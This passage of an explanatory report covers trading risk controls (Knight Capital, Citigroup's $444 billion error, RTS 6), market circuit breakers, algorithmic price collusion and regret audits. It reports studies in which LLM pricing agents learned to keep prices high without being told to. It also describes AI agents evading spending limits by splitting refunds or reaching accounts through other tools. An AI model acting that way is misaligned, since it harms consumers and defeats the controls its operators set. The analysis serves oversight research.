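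Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so the detection delay was short. Nearly all the harm came from the stopping delay. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They then tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began sending erroneous orders too. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works with everything else that has changed.

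Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions. At that average rate, the account would have passed the limit in roughly a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

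This is approximate because the positions did not grow evenly, the account also held positions from other sources, and the final totals exclude shares that Knight bought and sold again along the way. Still, an error of several seconds would hardly change the conclusion. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000.

### The rules that Knight had already broken

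The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year, though the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to November 2011. It required both automatic limits and paperwork to show that they worked:

| Duty under the market access rule | What Knight did |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit | Relied on a monitoring screen that could not block orders |
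| Reject erroneous or duplicate orders | Checked orders before they entered the router but did not compare them with those leaving it |
| Keep a written description of the controls | Was still adding a trading desk to it in July 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Did not consider whether the router could malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | Certified that Knight had "processes" to comply |

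Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the department had largely just listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Such an assessment can find broken controls but is poor at finding missing ones. The chief executive did not notice the faulty wording of the certificate and believed that the controls complied.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but missed the chance to review whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

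The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it could have added little to Knight's own reasons for preventing the accident. The rule was sound and ignoring it cost Knight heavily, but no outsider had checked that the stop existed.

### How each limit works

The market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), describes the results required and leaves most of the methods to the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, is more specific and requires firms to have all the controls below.

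| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from the market | An order of the wrong size at a normal price |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks single orders that are unusually large, in money or in number of shares | A large order split into small ones |
| Maximum message limit | Caps how many new, changed and cancelled orders the firm sends | A few very large orders |
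| Execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Harm done before it reaches that number |
| Market and credit limits | Block orders that would take on too much risk for a client, a trader or the whole firm | A bad trade within the limit |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of an unusual event | Any fault that staff do not act on |
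| Kill switch | Cancels some or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at once | Trades that have already gone through |

The controls differ most in how much they depend on people. A price collar, volume limit or throttle works automatically. An alert needs a human response, and at Knight's average rate, the five seconds allowed for that response would have added about 7,400 trades and $12 million of unwanted positions. A kill switch works quickly, but someone must first decide to press it. Knight's technicians spent most of 45 minutes trying to repair the router before they stopped it.

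A firm also needs several controls because each covers a different kind of mistake. Knight had a price collar set at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, which included all 212 of the orders in question. A maximum order size would not have helped either, because Power Peg sent ordinary child orders, but far too many of them. ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to the customer's original order, each child order and the running total of child orders. It says the limit on the running total is meant to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, as Power Peg was.

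### Setting limits slowly and enforcing them quickly

Legislators took years to decide that every firm must have price collars and throttles. They left each firm to set the numbers, which depend on what it trades and how much it can afford to lose. Under ESMA's briefing, a firm's trading, risk and compliance staff should set the numbers together and document their reasons, which may take weeks. A computer then checks every order against the numbers without waiting for a human decision.

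The arrangement works because all the slow decisions come before the order. It still works when the algorithm changes, because a price collar doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the price. A firm that retrains its model may have to test it again, but the existing volume limit will still block an oversized order from the new version.

Limits nonetheless go out of date. A fund's normal order may double in size, or a narrow price collar may block half the firm's legitimate trades when the market is volatile. ESMA asks firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise the settings. It also warns that some firms now use advanced AI to generate the signals on which their older trading programs act, and wants them to consider the full range of possible signals when they set the limits. RTS 6 also requires a yearly check, in which the firm assesses its own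 systems and writes a report that its internal audit team (if it has one) audits and senior managers approve. As part of this check, the firm must confirm that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

The rules also aim to stop traders from avoiding the limits. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings they can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds. It also says traders should not be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it into smaller ones. In the United States, the broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer sends the orders.

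### The $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units and created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates conduct in UK financial markets.)

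A single pop-up window then displayed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader confirmed the remaining $196 billion, and after a few more blocks, $189 billion reached an algorithm that would sell the shares in small portions over the day. Further controls suspended $163 billion of that while the algorithm was running. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled what was left 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million.

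The controls worked well relative to the size of the original mistake, since over 99% of the order never reached the market. This was partly because the algorithm sold slowly. If it had sent everything at once, far more would have been sold in 14 minutes. But the $1.4 billion that was sold was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Stockholm's main share index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes before recovering most of the loss, according to Treasury & Risk's *Five-Minute Flash Crash Hits Nordic Equity Markets* (2022).

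Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London, though its equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. It had a limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, but the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so much of it fit under the limit. The intended order averaged $166,000 per company. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. (This authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms.) Another control, which suspended live orders, was too loose because Citigroup had relaxed it at the start of the Covid pandemic and not reviewed it since.

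Human monitoring failed almost completely. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it passed on none of 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed it up four hours later.

The Prudential Regulation Authority and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In June 2018, the auditors tested 19 controls on the trading desk that later made the mistake. They found four badly designed but judged that all 19 were operating effectively, and gave the desk an overall score of 79%. Such a score measures how well existing controls work, so a missing basket limit cannot lower it. The firm had corrected most of the auditors' findings by May 2022. The two regulators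 fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### What supervisors found at other firms

The Nordic crash prompted ESMA to examine other firms. ESMA (2024) announced a joint exercise with national supervisors, who had already sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) covers the results, which came out in July 2025. It reports that most firms had built automatic checks into their trading, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA's briefing of February 2026 largely responded to these findings.

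In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders. Many placed them at an internal gateway, a server that every order must pass through before leaving the firm, so that orders that broke a limit were blocked. The weaknesses were mainly in the people and procedures around the controls. At some firms, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, compliance staff did not understand them well, or the testing of new algorithms covered too few market conditions.

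These findings are encouraging, but the evidence behind them is fairly thin. The FCA read the firms' self-assessments, requested data and held meetings. It does not report sending faulty orders through the systems to test them. The ten specialist trading firms also may not resemble a large bank, where an order can pass through several older systems. Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them.

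The FCA also did little follow-up. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it required two of the ten firms to attest that they were making progress, and by September 2025 it had made no further data requests as part of this work. A supervisor that wanted stronger evidence could require each firm to simulate the Knight or Citigroup error in a test system and report how many orders got past its controls.

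### Pausing a whole market

A firm's own limits cannot help when many firms sell at once, each within its own limits. Exchanges therefore have automatic pauses, often called circuit breakers. The best-known example is from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss.

A fund manager had begun to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm set the pace of selling by trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

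At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (IFM, 2011). The software is designed to prevent a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders, which push prices down further. When trading resumed, there were more buyers, and the contract's price began to rise. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

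Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but was long enough for other computers to withdraw orders or place new ones. The pause probably helped, but the timing of the recovery is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the software triggers a pause only after an extreme fall, and prices often recover from such falls anyway.

The disruption was worse for shares than for futures. Many computerised traders withdrew from the market, and some shares changed hands for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this made matters worse, since sellers could send their orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. In June 2010, the SEC approved a common pause for all US exchanges. Trading in a share stopped everywhere for five minutes if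 its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Pauses can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, under a later version of these rules, US exchanges stopped trading almost 1,300 times, often in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading. The choice of trigger also matters. According to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022), the Stockholm exchange had a separate threshold for each share during the Nordic crash, so a fall across many shares could move the index sharply without being extreme for any one share. A month after the crash, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, told Euronews (2022) that a discussion of how exchanges design their pauses "might well be warranted".

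### Harm that breaks no limit

Limits compare an order, or a running total, with a number, so they cannot detect misconduct in which every order has a normal size and price. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares for slightly more than the market price. The trader places orders to buy 50,000 shares just below that price, with no intention of buying any. Other traders' programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their bids. The trader sells the 1,000 shares and cancels the orders to buy. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, though any of the buy orders would have been legal if the trader had intended to buy the shares.

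Detecting spoofing requires comparing many orders over time and often finding evidence of what the trader intended. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have a separate surveillance system that searches for suspicious patterns. The system only has to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people are involved. Staff then investigate, which takes longer. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing E-mini contracts, including on the day of the flash crash almost five years earlier. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

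A firm can be good at one kind of control and bad at the other, but Citigroup's London brokerage had trouble with both. In 2022, in a separate case from the $444 billion order, the FCA fined it about £12.6 million for gaps in its surveillance. At some of the ten firms in the 2025 review, a few people had to investigate many alerts.

Limits also don't catch harm that consists of many decisions by different companies, each acceptable on its own. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any single price being unusual. In such cases, a tighter limit would mostly block honest business.

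### Slowing the market down

Some economists want to change the market itself. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that the problem is continuous trading, in which an exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. When news changes the value of a share, existing offers are briefly out of date. The fastest trader can take them before their owners withdraw them, and a lead of a millionth of a second is enough to get all the profit.

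Their main evidence comes from the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The prices of the two should move together, and they do over minutes, but they are almost unrelated over a few thousandths of a second. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity to profit from this gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, because traders became faster. Their speed affected who made the profit, but the profit per opportunity stayed about the same.

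"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposes frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. If one trader were 0.1 milliseconds faster than the rest, that lead would matter only when news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. Even then, if several traders were equally fast, they would have to compete by offering a better price.

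Later work suggests that a lot of money is at stake in the races. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. They found about one race a minute for each large share. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

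Speed bumps are a milder version of the same idea. The American exchange IEX passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. In that time, the exchange can update the prices of certain orders already waiting there. The effects of a speed bump depend heavily on its design. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one that some professional traders could avoid for their own quotes. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that these traders benefited, while trading became more expensive across the Canadian market.

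Critics of batch auctions point out that an exchange that adopts them on its own may lose business to continuous exchanges, and that traders could find it harder to offset a risk quickly if markets hold their auctions at different times. Experience gives these critics some support. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020. In Europe, such auctions run alongside continuous trading.

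Delays of this length are far too short for people to intervene. At one auction every tenth of a second, Knight's router could still have traded in 27,000 auctions. The delays would, however, make it easier for firms to run automatic checks. When a race lasts 5 millionths of a second, a firm that spends 2 of them checking its order may lose, so it has a reason to keep its checks short. In a batch auction, the same check puts it at almost no disadvantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim similarly say that continuous trading rewards firms for giving up reliable code for speed.

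### Whether the same limits would work for AI agents

Automatic limits suit trading partly because of how trading works. Some of the conditions that make them effective also hold for AI agents, but others do not:

| Condition | Trading algorithm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions come with numbers | Every order has a quantity and nearly all have a price | True of payments, but not of most emails or changes to files |
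| All actions pass through one point | Firms can send every order through a gateway | True only if the operator closes every other route |
| Harm builds up over many actions | Usually | Often, but one deletion can do all the damage |
| Stopping halfway is safe | Fairly, though the firm may be left with unwanted shares | Depends on the task |
| The law requires limits | Yes, in the US, EU and UK | Not in general |

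Payments meet these conditions best. The retailer's refund agent, for example, handles 10 requests a second and normally approves 60% of them, or 360 a minute. The retailer could add a throttle that stops the agent after 420 refunds in a minute. If a fault made the agent approve everything, the throttle would stop it after 42 seconds, when about 168 of the 420 refunds would be undue. Without the throttle, the agent would pay about 14,400 undue refunds in an hour. A limit of €200 per refund would not catch this fault, since each refund could be a normal size.

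The throttle would miss a fault that left the total unchanged, such as paying dishonest customers instead of honest ones. An agent might also learn to split a €400 refund into two of €200, as a trader might split a blocked order, so the retailer should limit the total per customer as well.

Numerical limits work less well for other actions. No number distinguishes a harmless email from one that reveals a customer's medical history, so a cap of 100 emails an hour would let the harmful one through. A company can instead forbid certain recipients or files, or have software inspect the content. Inspecting content requires judgement, which software gets wrong more often than a comparison of two numbers.

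Companies can probably do more about the gateway than about the other conditions. A trading firm controls the connection to the exchange, whereas an AI agent may be able to reach the same account through a payment tool, a web browser or a program it wrote. Limiting the payment tool does little if the agent can log in through the browser, so the company has to keep passwords and keys away from the agent and let the gateway use them on the agent's behalf.

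RTS 6 also requires that when a broker lets clients trade directly on an exchange, their orders always pass through limits that only the broker can change, even if the clients have their own limits. Payment and cloud companies could set similar limits on their customers' agents. At PocketOS, a cloud provider rule delaying any deletion of backups by a day would have prevented the worst of the loss, whatever the agent did and whichever version was running.

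## Testing pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Limits on single actions cannot catch prices that are merely too high, so competition authorities have to catch them. The authorities usually look for an agreement between sellers, such as one made at a meeting or by email, but pricing algorithms can reach high prices without one.

### High prices without an agreement

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that US courts now expect evidence of an express agreement before they find firms liable for fixing prices. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high merely by watching and reacting to each other, does not break the law. One reason is that a court can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react to its prices.

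In a conventional compliance check, the compliance team searches staff emails, warns salespeople not to talk to competitors and perhaps reads the algorithm's instructions. If the algorithm learned by itself to keep prices high, the team will find nothing wrong.

To see how this can happen, take two online shops, A and B, that sell similar products. The market is one that Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated, converted here into euros. The product costs A €10 and B €20. Each customer would pay some random amount between €0 and €100 for each shop's version, and buys the better deal or nothing. Competition leads to prices of €50 and €55, at which neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. These are the daily profits if 1,000 customers visit:

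| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €55 | €15,950 | €11,419 |
| €60 | €65 | €16,938 | €12,206 |
| €50 | €65 | €17,550 | €10,631 |

Both shops earn more at the high prices in the second row. A could earn about €610 more by cutting its price to €50, as in the third row. But if B responds the next day by cutting its own price to €55, A earns about €990 less that day than it did at the high prices, which more than cancels the gain. If each shop's algorithm occasionally tries a price cut and tracks what follows, both can learn to avoid price cuts with no instruction other than to maximise their own shop's profit.

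### Evidence from simulations and petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that pricing programs learned to keep prices high in simulations of Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program estimated how profitable every price would be after each combination of recent prices, then usually chose the most profitable one and sometimes tried others. The programs had no prior information about the market and could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other responded with temporary cuts of its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

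The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 34 years to complete 300,000 rounds. Some researchers also doubted that the programs had really learned to collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a 2022 study by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who concluded that the simulations did not provide enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude.

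Newer algorithms have weakened the objection that learning to collude takes too long. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more advanced learning method that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

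The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, the team predicted each station's adoption from whether its brand's headquarters had adopted it.

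Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both adopted the software, by 28% according to their 2020 working paper. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. The researchers could not observe the algorithms, so their study does not show that the algorithms learned to retaliate. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought their software from the same supplier, a2i Systems. That supplier's product design might explain part of the increase.

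High prices can also result from a mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the most profitable price. Suppose shop A ignores shop B's prices when it estimates demand. If both shops happen to raise their prices together, A loses few customers and wrongly concludes that its customers hardly care about price. Neither shop threatens the other, so an investigator looking for retaliation would not find any.

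### Language models as price setters

Language models do not need thousands of rounds of practice to learn to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments, begun in 2023, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

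The team ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profit. The other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A compliance officer would probably have approved either set.

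The agents' notes suggest that prices stayed high because the agents were avoiding price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether these sentences affected the agents' behaviour, the team returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices.

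GPT-4 is now several generations old, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. The effect seems to depend on how similar the agents are. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which language models raised prices by about 22%, but by only 7 to 10% when the competing agents differed from each other.

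Companies may not be able to blame their pricing software. According to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that a firm has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. That raises the question of how a firm could show that its algorithm competes.

### Measuring regret

Hartline and colleagues propose to test the prices an algorithm has charged instead of looking for an agreement. A seller that competes should charge roughly the most profitable price, given what its competitors are charging. Its regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, under a different pricing rule:

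*R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]*

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *pₜ* is the price in round *t*, *c* is the cost of one unit, and *xₜ(p)* is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price *p*. The rule *σ* replaces each price with another, for example €50 whenever the seller charged €60. The auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

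When A charges €60 and B charges €65, A earns €16,938 from 1,000 customers. At €50 it would have earned €17,550, the most possible at any price in steps of €5. A's regret is therefore about €612 per 1,000 customers, or 61 cents each. At the competitive prices of €50 and €55, its regret is zero.

The calculation uses B's actual prices. A may object that B would have retaliated against a price cut, but the audit deliberately excludes this response because the threat of retaliation is what keeps the prices high.

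The rule can also replace some prices and leave others alone. Suppose A can recognise customers who would pay no more than €50 at either shop. It charges them €30 and everyone else €66, the same as B. No single price would have earned A more, so A would pass a simpler test that compares its profit with what the best single price would have earned. But A would have earned more by charging €60 whenever it charged €66, and the regret audit detects this. Hartline and colleagues later showed that both sellers can pass the simpler test while keeping prices above the competitive level, even when neither has special information about its customers.

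### The data an audit needs

For each round, the seller must record the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each possible price. The auditor does not need the algorithm's code or the competitors' records. The audit then has four steps:

1. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. This works only if the algorithm sometimes tries them. If it charges €50 with a probability of 5%, the auditor counts each sale at €50 twenty times.
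2. The auditor uses these estimates to calculate the seller's regret.
3. Since the auditor may not know the seller's cost, it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit.

The original version required the algorithm to have some chance of charging every possible price, but the 2025 refinement does not. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Sales at €50, for example, cannot exceed sales at €45, because people do not buy more when the price rises. A seller that avoids certain prices can therefore still pass, but the missing data make passing harder.

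The audit needs a huge amount of data. Enough rounds to distinguish a regret of at most *r* from one of at least 2*r* is:

*T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²*

In this formula, *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* is the highest of them, *π* is the lowest probability with which the algorithm uses any price, and *α* is the accepted chance of error. With five possible prices up to €100, each used at least 5% of the time, a regret *r* of 30 cents and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 17 billion rounds, or 54 years at 10 prices a second.

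The formula covers the worst case, so the estimates may be good enough much sooner. But the margin of error in step 4 comes from the same calculation, and with fewer than a quarter of those rounds, no seller in this example could pass. More experimenting would shorten the audit but cost the seller profit. For now, the audit suits only very busy online markets, as its designers acknowledge, and even there it needs a tighter margin of error. They also leave open how to run it continuously instead of over a fixed number of rounds, which would require a test whose results an auditor can read at any time.

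### What a pass proves

A pass shows that, for some plausible level of its costs, the seller was charging close to the most profitable price given its competitors' actual prices. The result applies only to the audit period, not to the algorithm in general. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a competitive and a collusive program passes if the coin picks the competitive one.

The outcome of the audit depends heavily on which costs the auditor considers plausible. In the simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, A's estimated regret at its true cost of €10 was about €1.20 per customer, partly because the algorithm kept experimenting with other prices. If the auditor assumed a cost of €30, the estimate fell to about 30 cents. With a limit of 60 cents, A would pass if the auditor considered a cost of €30 plausible, because €60 is a sensible price for a shop with that cost. To prevent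 this, an auditor could check invoices, and a software supplier could log the cost each shop enters.

Failing the test does not prove collusion either. If A charged only €40 while B charged €55, A's regret at its true cost would be 99 cents, more than when both prices were too high. Hartline and colleagues reply that sellers can reasonably be expected to optimise because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. That is a poor reason to penalise a shop for charging low prices, and a regulator could avoid doing so by counting only the profit a seller gave up by not charging less.

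A more fundamental objection is that a seller can have low regret while prices are high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider a market in which the first seller uses any algorithm that reliably learns to have low regret. The second seller then draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution. Because it never reacts to the first seller, it cannot make threats. If the second seller chooses the distribution to raise its own profit, both sellers still end up charging near-monopoly prices, and both benefit.

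Hartline and colleagues answer that the second seller would fail the audit, because it could have earned more against the prices the first seller actually charged. High prices cannot last if both sellers have low regret. This answer is sound for a regulator who audits the whole market, but one seller passing is weak evidence that its customers pay a competitive price.

Xu and colleagues describe coordination that an auditor may miss by examining each seller separately, even if the audit covers every seller. Their example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins. If two bidders independently bid random amounts between €0 and €1, the highest bid averages 67 cents. If they always bid the same random amount, it averages 50 cents, but each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Random variation in honest bidders' bids also produces some regret, so an audit lenient enough to pass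 them may pass the coordinated bidders too.

Agents built on the same language model can drift towards similar bids without any plan. In tests of 20 models, the unexplained parts of the bids were weakly correlated (0.053) when two agents used the same model and almost uncorrelated when they used different ones. Comparing pairs of bidders would reveal stronger links, but in 24 days of data from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, many bidders moved together for what may be lawful reasons. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent operators in a market. In their data, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators.

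Auditors can also test for collusion by querying a copy of the algorithm. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, freeze each seller's pricing policy and record how it responds to every combination of recent prices. They then map which prices lead to which, and look for patterns typical of punishment followed by a return to high prices. In tests on Q-learning programs, two features of the map correlated strongly with excess profits.

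This method does not require years of sales data, but the result applies only to the frozen copy. Also, a language model that reads its own notes can receive far too many inputs to map. The regret audit avoids both problems because it uses prices from live operation, whichever version of the algorithm set them.

### Restricting data and shared software

Lawmakers and enforcers have mostly restricted the data that pricing software uses and the ways competitors can share it. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let competing landlords share confidential information and align their rents.

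The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a settlement that prohibits RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may not train its models on data from active leases. The training restriction applies each time RealPage retrains a model. According to a Department of Justice announcement, a court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

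A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a separate case brought by renters, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, so neither outcome establishes when pricing software breaks the law.

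California and New York passed laws on pricing software in 2025. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It forbids businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York's law targets software that coordinates rents among residential landlords. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, had not become law by July 2026.

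These rules are much easier to check than regret. A monitor can inspect which data enter the software without estimating what tenants would have paid at other rents. But shops A and B share neither software nor confidential data, and need only see each other's public prices. The RealPage settlement still allows the use of such prices. In a related filing, the U.S. Department of Justice treats an asking rent as public if a landlord would quote it to an ordinary prospective tenant.

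| How prices became high | Restrictions on data and shared software | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords pool confidential data through one supplier | Cover it directly | Detects it only if rents are too high for every plausible cost |
| Separate algorithms learn to retaliate, using public prices | Do not cover it | Detects it, given enough data and a reliable cost estimate |
| One seller learns while the other uses fixed probabilities | Do not cover it | Detects it only if the auditor tests both |
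| Agents on the same model make similar random choices | Probably do not cover it | May miss it |

Regulators could ban every exchange of information between algorithms, including the signals that prices carry. However, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are markets in which a seller that makes full use of its own results inevitably gains valuable information about its competitors' behaviour. A strict ban would therefore rule out algorithms that find competitive prices as well as those that collude. The proof relies on specially constructed markets, which may not be typical, but it is a good reason to avoid a blanket ban.

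They suggest examining shared suppliers and flows of sensitive data more closely, and offering legal protection to sellers whose algorithms pass a statistical test. That protection would give sellers a reason to keep the records needed for an audit. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate their costs, so a regulator should verify a seller's costs before granting it.

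## Detecting a change in behaviour from live data

An agent's logs grow with every action, and an auditor can examine them as they are written instead of waiting until the end of the year. Accountants call this continuous auditing. It began in 1989 at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Miklos Vasarhelyi and a colleague built software that monitored the company's billing data and raised an alarm when the figures looked wrong.

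Continuous auditing software compares transactions with expected values, checks whether controls such as access permissions still work, and updates the auditors' view of which parts of the business are riskiest. For example, it may compare the addresses of suppliers and employees, since a match could mean that an employee has invented a supplier to collect the payments. The checks run hourly, daily or monthly, depending on how often the records change. Poorly chosen rules can produce thousands of false alarms.

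Many of these checks look for single suspicious transactions, but a faulty agent may not produce any. If a refund agent becomes slightly too generous, each refund may look reasonable, and the fault shows up only as a change in the rate of bad decisions. Detecting that change requires a statistical test.

### Why a daily significance test fails

An ordinary significance test might give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for an auditor who tests once a year. An auditor who repeats the test every day on that day's data can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a system that never changes, with a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days.

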